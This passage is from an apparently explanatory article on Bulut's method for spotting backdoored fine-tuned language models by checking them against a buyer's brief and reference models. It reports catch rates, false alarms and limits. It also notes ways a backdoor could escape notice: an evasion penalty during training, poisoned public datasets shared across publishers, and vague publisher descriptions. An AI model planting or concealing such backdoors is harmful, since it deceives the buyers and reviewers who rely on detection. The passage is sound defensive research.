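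The second and third rows matter most for the comparison with MassVet. The same weights passed or failed depending on what the brief allowed, whereas a detector trained only to recognise backdoors can't take the brief into account. Bulut points out that the clean models used to test earlier detectors did ordinary tasks. As far as he knows, none had a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor, or a backdoor-like change that the user had asked for.

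The method is far from a general detector. It works best on backdoors that replace a whole token, like the one Bulut designed it around. It caught only 2 of 16 harmful models with hidden changes that another language model had proposed. If one fine-tune in 100 had the main backdoor, about 28% of the method's alarms would be correct at the measured error rates. A simple script that read the same page also found 40 of the 47 backdoors, but it wrongly flagged 26 clean models, compared with the method's 7.

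Running the models worked better than reading their weights. Bulut gave the base and the fine-tune six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that the fine-tune made at least twice as likely as the base did. With that list, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. But the attacker wasn't trying to evade detection, and a penalty like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used might have hidden the backdoor from this comparison.

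The reference models were also more convenient than a public collection would be, because Bulut trained them himself on the same kind of task and with the same settings as the models under review. Public fine-tunes would cover many subjects and training methods, so an untampered model on an unusual subject might resemble none of them. A public collection could also include poisoned models. If several publishers had trained on the same poisoned dataset, their shared backdoor would start to look like a normal result of fine-tuning, much as an app copied hundreds of times can look like a common library.

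The brief was also reliable in Bulut's scenario, because the buyer had commissioned the fine-tune and knew what it should do. For a downloaded checkpoint, the only description of the changes usually comes from the publisher, who may have planted the backdoor. That description can still be useful if it is specific. If a publisher claims only to have improved the model's French, that doesn't explain why the model would send web requests to a new address. A claim of "improved general performance" is less useful because it could cover almost any change.
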